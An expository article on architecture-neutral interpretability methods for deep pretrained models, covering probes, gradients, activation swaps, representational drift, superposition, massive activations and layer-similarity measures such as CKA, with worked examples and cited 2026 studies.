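# Model-agnostic methods for analysing representations and information flow in deep pretrained models

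## What it means to explain the inside of any network

A deep pretrained model is a neural network that turns an input into an output through a long series of learned steps. Engineers choose the kind of steps and the training procedure. Training then sets the millions or billions of numbers that determine what each step computes, and nobody writes down what those numbers mean. Researchers have therefore developed methods to find out what information a network holds at each step and how that information reaches the output. Some of these methods work on only one kind of network, while others need so little from the network that they apply, at least in principle, to almost any design.

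### Layers, activations and pretraining

A deep network computes its output in a series of steps called layers. A language model first cuts its text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a vector (a list of numbers) for each one. Each layer multiplies these vectors by matrices of learned numbers, called weights, applies a simple nonlinear function and passes the results to the next layer. The depth of a network is the number of layers applied in sequence. For a given input, the vector at layer $\ell$ and position $t$ is called an activation and written $h_{\ell,t}$. The readout follows the last layer and, in a language model, turns the final activation into a score for every token in the vocabulary.

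The weights start out random. In pretraining, developers train the network on a very large and varied body of data, often to predict the next token. An algorithm repeatedly adjusts every weight in the direction that reduces the error, which it finds using gradients, the derivatives of the error with respect to the weights. The same procedure can compute derivatives with respect to activations, which several analysis methods use. A foundation model is a large network pretrained on broad data and then adapted to many tasks.

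This procedure does not assign concepts to layers, so researchers have to look for what each layer encodes. If a layer comes to encode whether a word is a noun, it does so because that helped prediction.

### How four kinds of network pass information along

Most current language models are transformers. At each token position a transformer keeps a running vector, the residual stream, to which every layer adds its results. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, write the update (without its normalisation steps) as

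$$h'_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}), \qquad h_\ell = h'_\ell + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell).$$

The MLP, or multi-layer perceptron, transforms each position separately. Attention moves information between positions. It computes a query vector $q_t$ at the current position, and a key $k_i$ and a value $v_i$ at every position so far, and returns an average of the values that favours positions whose keys match the query:

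$$o_t = \sum_{i \le t} \frac{\exp(q_t^\top k_i/\sqrt{d})}{\sum_{j \le t}\exp(q_t^\top k_j/\sqrt{d})}\, v_i,$$

where $d$ is the length of the key vectors. A transformer can therefore fetch something directly from any earlier token. The price, as *Kalman Delta Networks* (2026) notes, is a store of keys and values that grows with every token.

A state-space model such as Mamba does without that store. Each layer carries a recurrent state $s_t$ from token to token and updates it by

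$$s_t = A_t s_{t-1} + B_t x_t, \qquad y_t = C_t^\top s_t.$$

Here $x_t$ is the input from the layer below, $A_t$ sets how much of the old state survives, $B_t$ sets what the layer writes into the state, and $C_t$ sets what it reads out. Mamba computes $A_t$, $B_t$ and $C_t$ from the current input, so one token can nearly reset the state while another leaves it almost unchanged (*Beyond State Capacity*, 2026). The state has a fixed size, and *Mambalaya* (2026) gives that size as 16 in the first version of Mamba and likens the state to a compressed summary of the text so far. The model cannot retrieve a detail once its states have lost it.

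A looped transformer applies the same layers several times in one pass. Running four layers eight times gives a depth of 32 with the weights of only four. *Monitoring latent reasoning in looped language models* (2026) traces the motivation to chain of thought, in which a model writes intermediate steps as text and then reads them back, whereas a looped model feeds its activations back in. "Layer 3" of such a model refers to one set of weights but a different set of activations for each iteration. *A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models* (Blayney, Arroyo and colleagues, 2026) found that each iteration tends to repeat the stages of an ordinary deep network.

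In a mixture of experts, many smaller MLPs take the place of the single MLP in a layer. A router looks at the activation $h$, picks a small set $S(h)$ of these experts and adds up their outputs $E_e(h)$ with learned routing weights $g_e(h)$:

$$\mathrm{MoE}(h) = \sum_{e \in S(h)} g_e(h)\, E_e(h).$$

Barez and colleagues cite mixture-of-experts models with 8 to more than 256 experts per layer, so two tokens at the same layer can pass through different weights. The designs also overlap, since a looped transformer is still a transformer and many large transformers now use mixture-of-experts layers.

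### What a layer holds and what the network does with it

A language model asked to complete the sentence "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is" should produce 8 as the next token. The word "spider" appears in neither the prompt nor the answer, but the natural way to reach the answer is to first identify the animal as a spider. Gurnee and colleagues (2026) tried this prompt on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, and the model answered correctly. The open model Qwen also gets the spider question right without writing out any reasoning, according to Neuronpedia's *jacobian lens*, a page for inspecting such models.

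Whether the middle layers contain something that stands for "spider" and whether the model uses it to arrive at 8 are separate questions. *Explaining Explanations* (Gilpin, Bau and colleagues, 2018) distinguishes them as questions about representation and processing. An explanation of representation describes what information the network contains, which the paper compares to describing a program's internal data structures. An explanation of processing describes why a particular input leads to a particular output, like a trace of the program as it runs. The paper further divides explanations of representation by whether they study a whole layer, a single unit (one number in the activation), or a direction in activation space that combines many units.

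The two questions can have different answers. In another experiment, Gurnee and colleagues showed Sonnet 4.5 short passages in an unnamed language, such as Spanish, and gave it four kinds of task. The word "Spanish" appeared in their readout of the middle layers at similar rates in all four. They then replaced the "Spanish" component of the activations with a "French" one. When asked to name the language, the model answered French, and when asked for a famous author in that language, it answered Victor Hugo instead of García Márquez. But when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish, and it could still detect a French sentence inserted into the text. The continuation must have depended on information about the language, but not on that particular representation of it. The experiment used only eight passages, though the pattern was nearly uniform across them.

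A trivial way to explain a neural network's processing completely is to list every weight and operation. Gilpin and colleagues point out that such a listing is always available, but that no one can understand it. Useful explanations leave most of it out, so we have to ask how faithful they remain, meaning how closely they match what the network computes.

### Two meanings of "model-agnostic"

Ras, van Gerven and Haselager (2018), in *Explanation Methods in Deep Learning*, made both questions part of the field's job description. Explanation methods, on their account, should make aspects of a network's internal representations and information flow (the routes by which information at one point comes to affect later ones) interpretable to people. They also listed the properties that anyone should want in an explainer:

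- fidelity, or agreement with the network's mapping from inputs to outputs;
- interpretability, which they split into clarity (the explanation is unambiguous) and parsimony (it is simple);
- generalizability, the range of architectures to which the method applies;
- explanatory power, roughly the number of different questions the method can answer.

They considered fidelity arguably the most important, but fidelity as they define it is a weaker requirement than faithfulness. Barez and colleagues note that two models with identical input–output behaviour can carry out radically different computations, so an explanation could match every output and still describe the wrong mechanism.

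On generalizability, Ras and colleagues put model-agnostic methods at the top, by which they mean methods that use only inputs and outputs. LIME, which Ribeiro and colleagues introduced in 2016, is the standard example. To explain one prediction of a model $f$ on an input $x$, LIME makes many altered copies of $x$, for instance by deleting words, and records what $f$ outputs for each. It then fits a simple model $g$, usually a linear one, to those outputs:

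$$\hat g = \arg\min_{g}\; L(f, g, \pi_x) + \Omega(g).$$

The term $L$ measures how far $g$ departs from $f$, with weights $\pi_x$ that count copies close to the original most heavily, and $\Omega$ penalises complexity. The coefficients of $\hat g$ show which words pushed the output up or down. SHAP, from Lundberg and Lee in 2017, borrows a rule from game theory for sharing out a payoff among players. The credit for part $i$ of an input with $n$ parts is

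$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr],$$

where $N$ is the set of all parts and $v(S)$ is the model's expected output when it has only the parts in $S$. In words: add part $i$ to every possible selection of the other parts, and average the change. With more than a few parts there are too many selections to try, so the general version of SHAP estimates the sum from a sample.

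On the spider prompt, either method might well show that the score for 8 drops sharply without the word "webs". That would rule out a model that answers 8 to any question about legs. It would not show whether the model inferred "spider" or had memorised a similar sentence, because both kinds of model could produce the same numbers. Barez and colleagues argue that methods like these identify which inputs matter but not the computation that links them to the output.

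LIME and the general form of SHAP are strictly model-agnostic. They work on a transformer, a Mamba model or a decision tree because they do not look inside the model, so they give no direct information about its layers. Any method that gives such information has to look inside. *Toward Transparent AI* (Räuker, Ho and colleagues, 2022) calls this "inner" interpretability and distinguishes it from black-box techniques. An inner method cannot be strictly model-agnostic, but it can still be general in a weaker sense. Ras and colleagues reason that a method that relies on internal components generalises as far as other models share those components. Their example is a technique that needs convolutions (small filters that slide across an image) and so works only on networks that have them.

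Every deep network has activations, and almost every one is differentiable, because gradient descent could not have trained it otherwise. A method that needs only these properties is architecture-neutral and should apply to almost all of them. Plotting a transformer's attention weights is not architecture-neutral, because a pure Mamba model computes no such weights.

Researchers using a model-agnostic method still have to choose which vectors to examine. For example, a Mamba model has both a residual stream and a recurrent state in every layer, and *Residual Streams Read, Recurrent States Remember* (2026) describes separate gradient-based maps for the states. A method that runs on a new architecture may still give poorer results there, and Barez and colleagues caution that researchers developed and tested most current methods on transformers.

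### Four kinds of access

Architecture-neutral methods differ in what they require of the user. A user can't apply any of them with only a model's outputs, which are usually all that a commercial interface provides. A user who has the weights can do four things, each of which applies differently to the missing spider.

The least demanding method is to record activations. A researcher runs the web prompt, saves $h_{\ell,t}$ at every layer, and does the same for other prompts, some about spiders in quite different words and some about ants or beetles. If the activations for the spider prompts are far apart in the early layers and close together in the middle ones, the network has probably formed a representation that those prompts share. The recordings alone don't show what it represents, which might be "arachnid" or "things people are afraid of".

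To identify how a network represents a named concept, such as spiders, a researcher can collect prompts with known answers and train a small model, called a probe, to predict from an activation whether the prompt concerns a spider. A common form is $p = \sigma(w^\top h_{\ell,t} + b)$, where $\sigma$ converts the score into a probability and $w$ and $b$ are learned. Gurnee and colleagues used a simpler method. They averaged the activations over prompts that imply the same unstated concept and subtracted the average over all the concepts. Their prompts hinted at each concept through different cues and asked different questions about it. This variety is useful because a probe built only on prompts about webs might detect webs instead of spiders. A successful probe shows that the information can be decoded from the activation, but not that the model itself decodes it.

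Gradients measure how a small change in an activation affects later computation. The Jacobian $\partial h_{L,t'} / \partial h_{\ell,t}$ is the matrix of derivatives that gives the effect of a small change at layer $\ell$ and position $t$ on the final layer $L$ at position $t'$. Gurnee and colleagues averaged such matrices over a thousand prompts and passed the result through the model's readout, which yields a ranked list of the words that an activation tends to make the model produce. For the web prompt, "spider" appeared on the list at intermediate layers, although nobody had supplied a label for it. Räuker and colleagues warn that explanations from gradients are only as accurate as the local linear approximation they rely on. A derivative predicts the effect of a tiny change, so it may not predict the effect of a larger one, such as replacing one animal with another.

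To find out what a large change does, a researcher has to make one, and that takes the power to overwrite activations. Gurnee and colleagues took the directions $v_s$ and $v_a$ that their method associates with "spider" and "ant", set $V = [v_s\; v_a]$, and computed the coordinates $c = V^{\dagger}h$ of the activation along the two, where $V^{\dagger}$ is the pseudoinverse of $V$. They exchanged the two coordinates to get $\tilde c$ and wrote back

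$$h_{\text{new}} = h + V(\tilde c - c),$$

which leaves the rest of the activation alone. The model's top answer changed from 8 to 6. Over 50 prompts of this two-step kind, the swap brought the matching new answer to the top in 54% of trials on Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% on both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

The concept swap took effect earlier than the answer swap, by a median of about 17 percent, which suggests that the model used the concept before it had computed the answer. If the "spider" direction already contained some "8", so that swapping the concept replaced the answer directly, both swaps should have worked at the same depth.

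Overwriting also showed that much of what a probe picks up has relatively little effect on the answer. Gurnee and colleagues split each of their averaged probe vectors into a part they could build from a few of their word directions, which accounted for 10 to 15% of its variance, and a remainder. Swapping the first part changed the answer as intended in 61% of trials, compared with 28% for the remainder.

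A successful swap shows only that one route through the network works. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku names the capital of the state containing Dallas. When they suppressed the internal features for Texas and activated those for California, the answer changed from Austin to Sacramento. They also found a shortcut alongside the two-step route from Dallas to Texas to Austin. They report that their tools gave them satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that they chose their published examples from among these successes.

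## Why depth, size and new components make networks harder to explain

### The same concept lies along different directions at different depths

Experiments like the spider swap get harder as networks grow deeper. A researcher has to know which direction stands for "spider" at the layer being studied, and a direction found at layer 10 may not work at layer 50. *Interpretability of AI weather models via intermediate decoding* (2026) calls this representational drift, meaning that the features stay the same while the numbers that express them change with depth. Someone who compares raw activations from two layers could mistake this drift for a change in content.

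Drift is possible because the axes of the residual stream have no meaning of their own. *Off-Axis, On Purpose* (2026) cites a result by Elhage and colleagues that one can rotate the whole stream without changing what the network computes. If $R$ is a rotation, replace every activation $h$ with $Rh$, every matrix $W_{\text{in}}$ that reads from the stream with $W_{\text{in}}R^\top$, and every matrix $W_{\text{out}}$ that writes to it with $RW_{\text{out}}$. Since $R^\top R = I$, each layer receives the same input as before:

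$$W_{\text{in}}R^\top R h = W_{\text{in}}h.$$

Each layer passes the old vector on unchanged and adds to it, so a single rotation of the whole residual stream would affect layers 10 and 50 alike. Any difference between them has to come from what the layers add. A layer can write a concept along a new direction and cancel the component along the old one, and nothing in training penalises this.

Gangloff (2026), in *Concept vectors reflect only the symmetric part of the conceptual structure*, measured the drift for mathematical concepts in open language models. Each concept's vector was the average activation on texts about it, minus the average over all concepts. The cosine similarity between a concept's vectors in adjacent layers was 0.88 to 0.90, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular, and it decayed over 10 or 11 layers. Vectors built from randomly chosen texts drifted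 just as fast, so the drift is a property of the stream, not of the concepts. The pattern of similarities among the concepts hardly changed (a correlation of 0.98 to 0.99 between layers), as expected if the layers moved all the concepts together.

This drift is widespread. Henry (2026), in *Geometric Evolution Maps*, followed 17 concepts through 29 language models and compared each concept's direction at the start and end of the stretch of layers in which it forms. The mean cosine was 0.285, whereas estimation noise alone would have given about 0.97. But the drift can stop in later layers. Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, trained probes on Gemma-3-27B to predict which tasks the model would choose. Probes from layers 2 to 17 were almost perpendicular to those from layers 29 to 59 and transferred poorly to those layers. Within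 layers 29 to 59, a probe from one layer worked well on another.

Averaging a direction over many layers can therefore erase the signal it is meant to measure. *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking* (2026) recommends comparing two directions at the same layer, where the drift across layers affects both equally.

### Routes multiply with every block

Suppose a network has two residual blocks, $f_1$ and $f_2$, each of which adds its result to the stream. The output is

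$$h_2 = h_0 + f_1(h_0) + f_2\bigl(h_0 + f_1(h_0)\bigr).$$

If $f_2$ were linear, the last term would split into $f_2(h_0) + f_2(f_1(h_0))$, giving four routes: through neither block, through either one alone, or through both. Each further block doubles the number, so $L$ blocks give $2^L$ routes and 60 blocks give about $10^{18}$. A transformer layer contains two blocks (attention and the MLP), so a 30-layer model has that many routes, not counting those that attention adds between token positions. Real blocks are also nonlinear, so the routes' contributions do not separate cleanly.

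*Residual Networks Behave Like Ensembles of Relatively Shallow Networks* (2016) introduced this way of counting and found that only the short routes contributed gradient during training. *Multi-Residual Networks* (2016) points out that the number of routes through exactly $k$ of $n$ blocks is $\binom{n}{k}$. With 60 blocks, the routes through ten or fewer are less than one in ten million of the total, but there are still about 93 billion of them. Nobody can inspect that many one by one, so every practical method has to group them or discard most of them.

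The number of routes also makes it hard to judge a block by removing it. Deleting one block leaves half the routes, about $6 \times 10^{17}$, intact. In the 2016 experiments, deleting or reordering layers had only a modest effect on performance, and *Off-Axis, On Purpose* cites later work in which deleting or swapping adjacent layers preserved 72 to 95% of prediction accuracy. A small effect doesn't show that the block was unused, particularly since later layers may compensate for its absence.

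### More features than dimensions

Even a single layer is hard to explain one neuron at a time, because neurons are often polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated things. The usual explanation is superposition, in which a layer represents more features than it has dimensions.

Two neurons can represent three features if the features' directions are 120° apart, along $(1, 0)$, $(-\tfrac12, \tfrac{\sqrt3}{2})$ and $(-\tfrac12, -\tfrac{\sqrt3}{2})$. The first neuron responds to all three. Each feature can be read back by taking the dot product of the activation with the feature's direction and setting negative results to zero. When one feature is present at strength 1, this gives 1 for that feature and 0 for the others. When two are present at that strength, it gives ½ for each of those two. When all three are present, the activation is $(0, 0)$ and every reading is zero. The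 arrangement works only if features rarely occur together, which is plausible for language because most topics are absent from any given passage.

Interference shrinks as the layer gets wider. Liu, Liu and Gore (2025), in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, use a known limit on how close to perpendicular $N$ unit vectors $u_1, \dots, u_N$ can all be in $m$ dimensions:

$$\max_{a \neq b}\,(u_a^\top u_b)^2 \;\ge\; \frac{1}{m}\cdot\frac{N-m}{N-1}.$$

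When $N$ is much larger than $m$, the right-hand side is close to $1/m$, so at a width of 8,192 at least one pair of vectors must overlap by about 0.011 or more. In the readout matrices of four families of language models with up to 70 billion parameters, the mean squared overlap between token vectors fell roughly as $1/m$, as the paper's theory predicts. This result gives the theory only limited support, because the vocabularies have more tokens than the models have dimensions, which makes some overlap inevitable, and because random unit vectors also have a mean squared overlap of $1/m$.

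The main evidence for superposition in the middle layers comes from sparse autoencoders, which take considerable compute to train and learn to rewrite activations as sums of a few directions from a large dictionary. *Representational Capacity* (2026) cites the millions of interpretable features that researchers recovered from Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet, orders of magnitude more than the model's width. Barez and colleagues still treat superposition in large language models as a hypothesis. They note that such dictionaries can yield interpretable features even without superposition, and that neurons can become polysemantic even when there are enough dimensions.

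If the superposition hypothesis is right, a linear probe may give a poor reading of a feature that a more complex decoder could recover. According to the survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), in theoretical models a single linear map that recovers every combination of $k$ active features needs a width nearly proportional to $k^2$. Sparse optimisation, which searches for a small set of features that would explain the activation, can succeed with a width proportional to $k$.

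### A few enormous numbers

Some coordinates of an activation are thousands of times larger than the rest. In *Measuring Maximum Activations in Open Large Language Models*, Chen, Tian and colleagues (2026) ran 24 recent open models on the same 5,000 texts. Following an existing definition, they called an activation massive if its absolute value was above 100 and more than 1,000 times the median of the same vector. Twenty of the 24 models had at least one. The largest values ranged from the hundreds in Qwen3.5 models to about 700,000 in Gemma-3-27B.

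An activation in Gemma-3-27B has 5,376 coordinates. In the vector with the 700,000 outlier, the median coordinate size was 31. If all the other coordinates had that size, the outlier would account for 99.999% of the vector's squared length. Two such vectors that shared only the outlier would have a cosine similarity of 0.99999. Averaging over positions doesn't remove the outlier's effect. If only one position in a thousand had the outlier, the mean of that coordinate would still be about 700.

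These values tend to sit at a single token position and barely change from one input to another, according to *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (2026). A similarity score that they dominate therefore reflects very little of the input. A researcher can leave them out of a measurement, but the network depends on them. Su, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Massive Activations in Hybrid Linear Attention Large Language Models*, studied models that interleave full attention with linear attention, a recurrent alternative with a fixed-size state. When they deleted the four largest of these coordinates at the input to each full-attention layer, average accuracy fell by 22 to 64% relative to normal. The outliers in these hybrids peak immediately before each full-attention layer, a pattern that recurred in 12 public models with 1.2 to 397 billion parameters. Two layers of a hybrid can therefore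 look very different only because one comes right before full attention.

### Information outside the residual stream

Researchers who record only the residual stream at the current token can miss information that later affects the output. In a transformer, some of this information is in the attention cache, which holds the keys and values of earlier tokens. Each layer computes these from the residual stream at those earlier positions, so researchers can reconstruct them if they record the stream at every layer and position.

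Gilg and colleagues found signs of this in Gemma-3-27B. They gave the model two tasks to choose between, then copied the activation at the token that closes the user's turn into a second run with the tasks in the opposite order. Copying it at layers up to 24 had almost no effect on the choice, but copying it between layers 28 and 34 reversed the choice more than half the time. Adding a preference direction at the tokens that describe the tasks worked best earlier, at layers 17 to 26. The closing token therefore seems to be the wrong place to look for the choice before about layer 25.

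Gangloff also obtained very different results from different token positions. Concept vectors built from the last token of each text failed to separate members of a mathematical class, such as the abelian groups, from other objects. They scored 0.44 to 0.52 on the larger model, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Vectors built from the token that names the object scored 0.82 to 0.89. These vectors were also built from different texts, so position may not explain the whole gap.

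In a state-space model, the output at token $t$ contains only what $C_t$ reads from the recurrent state, so a recording of the residual stream at that token can miss information that determines later outputs. For example, if the state is $s_t = (3, 7)$ and $C_t = (1, 0)$, the output is 3, and the 7 contributes nothing to the residual stream at token $t$. If the state stays the same and $C_{t+1} = (0, 1)$, the next output is 7.

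*Residual Streams Read, Recurrent States Remember* handles this by fitting two maps from a Mamba state to the final layer. The first includes every later effect of the state, while the second includes only effects that pass through the block's current output, so it omits whatever the block carries forward for later tokens. Analysing a hybrid model such as Qwen3.5, which has three recurrent layers for every full-attention layer, requires recording both caches and states.

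In a mixture-of-experts model, the router's decisions also have to be explained. A router that picks 8 of 256 experts has about $4 \times 10^{14}$ possible selections at each layer, but the residual stream receives only the weighted sum of the chosen experts' outputs. Two different selections could produce nearly the same sum, so a researcher who wants to know which experts produced it has to record the selection or recompute it from the router's input.

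### Storage and access

Recordings soon become very large. For a model with 80 layers and a width of 8,192, at 2 bytes a number, one residual vector per layer takes

$$80 \times 8{,}192 \times 2 = 1{,}310{,}720 \text{ bytes},$$

or about 1.3 megabytes per token and 1.3 terabytes per million tokens. If the model were recurrent and each of its 8,192 channels had a state of 16 numbers, recording the states would add 21 megabytes per token.

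Storing the activations for Chen and colleagues' texts, about 19.5 million tokens, would take some 26 terabytes on a model of this size. They avoided this by storing only running statistics, such as the mean and the maximum. But with this approach, researchers have to decide beforehand what to measure, and they may have to run the model again to answer a new question.

Closed weights are a more serious obstacle. An interface that returns only text rules out all four kinds of access (recording, probing, gradients and overwriting) and leaves outsiders with input–output methods such as LIME. Outsiders can check a developer's findings about its own model's internals, such as Anthropic's spider experiment on Claude, only by repeating the experiment on an open model, which may work differently.

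Another experiment by Gilg and colleagues suggests that running the same text through an open model is a poor substitute for using the studied model's own activations. They trained two probes to predict Gemma's preferences, one on Gemma's activations and one on those of a separate text encoder. Under normal conditions, both probes scored harmless tasks higher than harmful ones. When a prompt gave Gemma an evil persona, the probe on Gemma's activations scored harmful tasks 1.15 points higher than harmless ones. The probe on the encoder's activations still scored them 1.01 points lower for the same conversations.

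### Whether more capable models are harder to interpret

Evidence on whether interpretability declines steadily as models improve is mixed and rather thin. In the most direct test, *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026) compared two image models trained on labelled pictures with four foundation models. They extracted features from each model with sparse autoencoders and selected those that mattered most for classifying 559 images, leaving 500 to 1,300 per model. Participants saw nine images that strongly activated a feature, heatmaps of where it responded, and a synthetic image designed to activate it. They then either clicked where they expected the feature to respond in a new image or described the feature in words.

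The analysis covered about 13,400 responses from 377 participants. Localizability measures how well participants predicted the location, where chance is 50. Plausibility measures how well their descriptions matched the images, where chance is 0.19. Agreement measures how similar different participants' descriptions were.

| Model | Training | Localizability | Plausibility | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
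| ViT-S (smaller) | labels | 80.3 | 0.274 | 0.493 |
| ViT-B | labels | 86 | 0.273 | 0.519 |
| DINOv2 | foundation | 71 | 0.259 | 0.433 |
| DINOv3 | foundation | 79.6 | 0.260 | 0.458 |
| CLIP | foundation | 79.7 | 0.266 | 0.440 |
| SigLIP | foundation | 71.4 | 0.253 | 0.443 |

ViT-B beat all four foundation models on every measure, although it is in the same size class. Participants also misjudged their own understanding, since they were most confident about DINOv2, which had the lowest localizability.

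Colin and colleagues found no significant correlation between interpretability and task performance, and conclude that the two are largely independent. Six models are too few to support this, because a correlation across six has to exceed about 0.8 in magnitude to be significant. All six correlations with image classification and segmentation were negative, from −0.48 to −0.77, while those with a third benchmark, on grouping image regions into objects, were close to zero. A moderate trade-off would also fit these numbers. Interpretability correlated strongly (0.82 to 0.99) with localizability, which is how tightly a feature's responses concentrate in one part of the image. DINOv3, whose training encourages local features, scored almost nine points higher on localizability than DINOv2, so the training objective may matter more than capability.

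Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel reported in 2023 that more capable models were not necessarily more interpretable, based on nine vision models. Their participants looked at example images and then picked which of two new images would activate a unit. Colin and colleagues repeated the task with uninformative examples as a baseline, and people still picked correctly 60% of the time for ResNet-50 and 54% for ViT-B/32, compared with 50% for guessing. The ranking of these two models reverses when each model's score is measured against its baseline.

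Whether a larger language model is harder to analyse depends on whether the researcher wants to read information from it or steer it. Reading can be easier in a larger model. Gangloff's probe for whether an object belongs to a mathematical class scored about 0.85 on a 7-billion-parameter model and 0.98 on a 32-billion-parameter model of the same family. The preference probes of Gilg and colleagues predicted choices better on Qwen-3.5-122B (a correlation of 0.94) than on Gemma-3-27B (0.87). But adding the probe's direction to the activations steered Gemma's choices almost completely, while the effect on Qwen was about 15 times smaller. The Qwen test was a pilot with only ten pairs of tasks, and Qwen, unlike Gemma, is a mixture of experts, so size may not explain the weaker steering.

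## Comparing layers and models by the similarity of their activations

Researchers compare layers by how each one arranges the same $n$ inputs, because the directions that represent features drift with depth and two models may have different numbers of coordinates. They record one vector per input at each layer and check whether inputs that are close together at one layer are also close together at the other. Each layer gives an $n \times n$ table of similarities between inputs, whatever its width, so a transformer layer with 4,096 coordinates can be compared directly with a convolutional layer with 1,024. The method needs only recorded activations, not labels or gradients.

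Comparing activations this way requires a single vector per input, but most networks produce many, one for each token or image patch. In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) averaged language-model activations over all tokens. For vision models they used the class token, an extra position that summarises the image. How this vector is chosen affects the result. In *The Truth Lies Somewhere in the Middle (of the Generated Tokens)* (2026), averaging over tokens gave higher similarity than using individual tokens.

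### Four measures and what they ignore

Let $X$ be the matrix of the first layer's activations, with one row per input and one column per coordinate, and let $Y$ be the corresponding matrix for the second layer. Let $X_c$ and $Y_c$ be $X$ and $Y$ with each column's mean subtracted.

Representational similarity analysis (RSA), which comes from neuroscience, computes the distance between every pair of inputs, once in $X$ and once in $Y$, and takes the rank correlation between the two lists of distances. The correlation is 1 if the pairs have the same order from closest to farthest in both layers.

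Canonical correlation analysis (CCA) looks for a weighted sum of the columns of $X$ and another of the columns of $Y$ that correlate as strongly as possible across the inputs:

$$\rho_1 = \max_{a,b}\; \mathrm{corr}(X_c a,\, Y_c b).$$

It then repeats the search among sums that are uncorrelated with those already found. A common score is the average of all the correlations. Invertible linear maps leave this score unchanged because weighted sums can undo them. This flexibility is a problem in wide layers. Once both layers have about as many independent coordinates as there are inputs, weighted sums can reproduce any pattern across the inputs, and every correlation is 1.

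Linear centered kernel alignment (CKA) is

$$\mathrm{CKA}(X,Y) = \frac{\lVert X_c^\top Y_c\rVert_F^2}{\lVert X_c^\top X_c\rVert_F\;\lVert Y_c^\top Y_c\rVert_F},$$

where $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. The numerator adds up the squared covariances between every coordinate of one layer and every coordinate of the other, and the denominator keeps the result between 0 and 1. Rotating the activations of either layer, or multiplying them all by the same number, doesn't change CKA.

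Mutual nearest-neighbour overlap lists the $k$ nearest neighbours of each input at each layer, $N_X(i)$ and $N_Y(i)$, and averages the fraction they share:

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{|N_X(i)\cap N_Y(i)|}{k}.$$

Distances matter only through their order, so stretching all of them by any increasing function leaves the overlap at 1.

Suppose a layer places four inputs at the corners of a square, $(\pm1,\pm1)$, and the next layer stretches the horizontal axis threefold, to $(\pm3,\pm1)$. Then $X_c^\top X_c$ is $4$ times the identity matrix, $X_c^\top Y_c$ has $12$ and $4$ on its diagonal, and $Y_c^\top Y_c$ has $36$ and $4$, so

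$$\mathrm{CKA} = \frac{12^2+4^2}{\sqrt{4^2+4^2}\,\sqrt{36^2+4^2}} = \frac{160}{204.9} \approx 0.78.$$

| Change to the square | CCA | CKA | RSA (Euclidean distance) | Neighbour overlap ($k=2$) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotate it | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Double both axes | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Stretch one axis threefold | 1 | 0.78 | 0.87 | 1 |

The stretch leaves the overlap unchanged here because the opposite corner is still the farthest, but with more inputs a stretch usually changes some neighbours. The stretch loses no information, since a later layer can undo it by dividing one weight by three. CCA is therefore the better measure for checking whether two layers hold the same linearly readable information, but not for finding which differences between inputs dominate a layer, because the stretch gives the horizontal axis nine times the variance of the vertical one.

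The same ambiguity arises in training. In *From Plato to Aristotle*, Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) trained linear autoencoders, which compress an input with one matrix $E$ and reconstruct it with another, $W$. For any invertible $V$, the pair $VE$ and $WV^{-1}$ produces exactly the same reconstructions, so the task does not determine how stretched the activations are. Under plain gradient descent, none of 500 pairs of runs reached a CKA of 0.99, even in the limit of infinite training data. With a penalty on large weights, runs agreed reliably when trained on 4,096 or more examples.

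### Why raw scores mislead

Two unrelated layers do not score zero on CKA. Shi and colleagues give the average score after randomly shuffling which row of $Y$ goes with which row of $X$:

$$\mathbb{E}[\mathrm{CKA}] = \frac{\sqrt{P_X P_Y}}{n-1}, \qquad P = \frac{(\sum_i\lambda_i)^2}{\sum_i\lambda_i^2},$$

where the $\lambda_i$ are the variances along a layer's principal axes and $P$ is its effective number of dimensions. The square has $P = 2$ and the stretched version has $P = 1.22$, so randomly matched corners score 0.52 on average. That makes the 0.78 much less impressive.

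More inputs lower this chance level, and wider layers tend to raise it. For random noise of width $d$ and $n$ inputs, it is roughly $d/(n+d)$. With 1,024 inputs, that is 0.5 at a width of 1,024 and 0.89 at a width of 8,192. Trained layers have fewer effective dimensions than coordinates, so their chance level is lower, but it still varies between models. For neighbour overlap with $k$ neighbours, the chance level is $k/(n-1)$ at any width, or about 0.01 with ten neighbours and 1,024 inputs.

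Damaging the data can therefore increase measured alignment. *The Truth Lies Somewhere in the Middle* reports that adding random noise to the activations raised CKA, as did breaking the correspondence between inputs. A debiased version of CKA leaves out each input's comparison with itself. Under shuffling, it averages zero and typically differs from zero by about 0.0014 with 1,024 inputs.

Depth also inflates similarity scores. Nobody knows beforehand which layers of two models correspond, so researchers often compare every pair and report the highest score. Two models with 24 and 32 layers have 768 pairs, and the highest of 768 chance scores will be well above the average. Gröger and colleagues simulated models made of unrelated random layers and found that the highest score was larger with 128 layers than with two. Since larger models are usually both wider and deeper, raw scores can rise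 with size even if their representations are no more alike.

The outlier coordinates that dominate cosine similarity can also dominate CKA. CKA squares covariances, so a coordinate whose standard deviation is 100 times that of the others counts 100 million times as much. If two layers share one such coordinate and their other 1,000 coordinates are unrelated, then with many inputs CKA is $10^8/(10^8+1000)$, or 0.99999. Centring removes an outlier that is the same for every input, as most massive activations nearly are, so the outliers that distort CKA are those that appear for some inputs and not for others.

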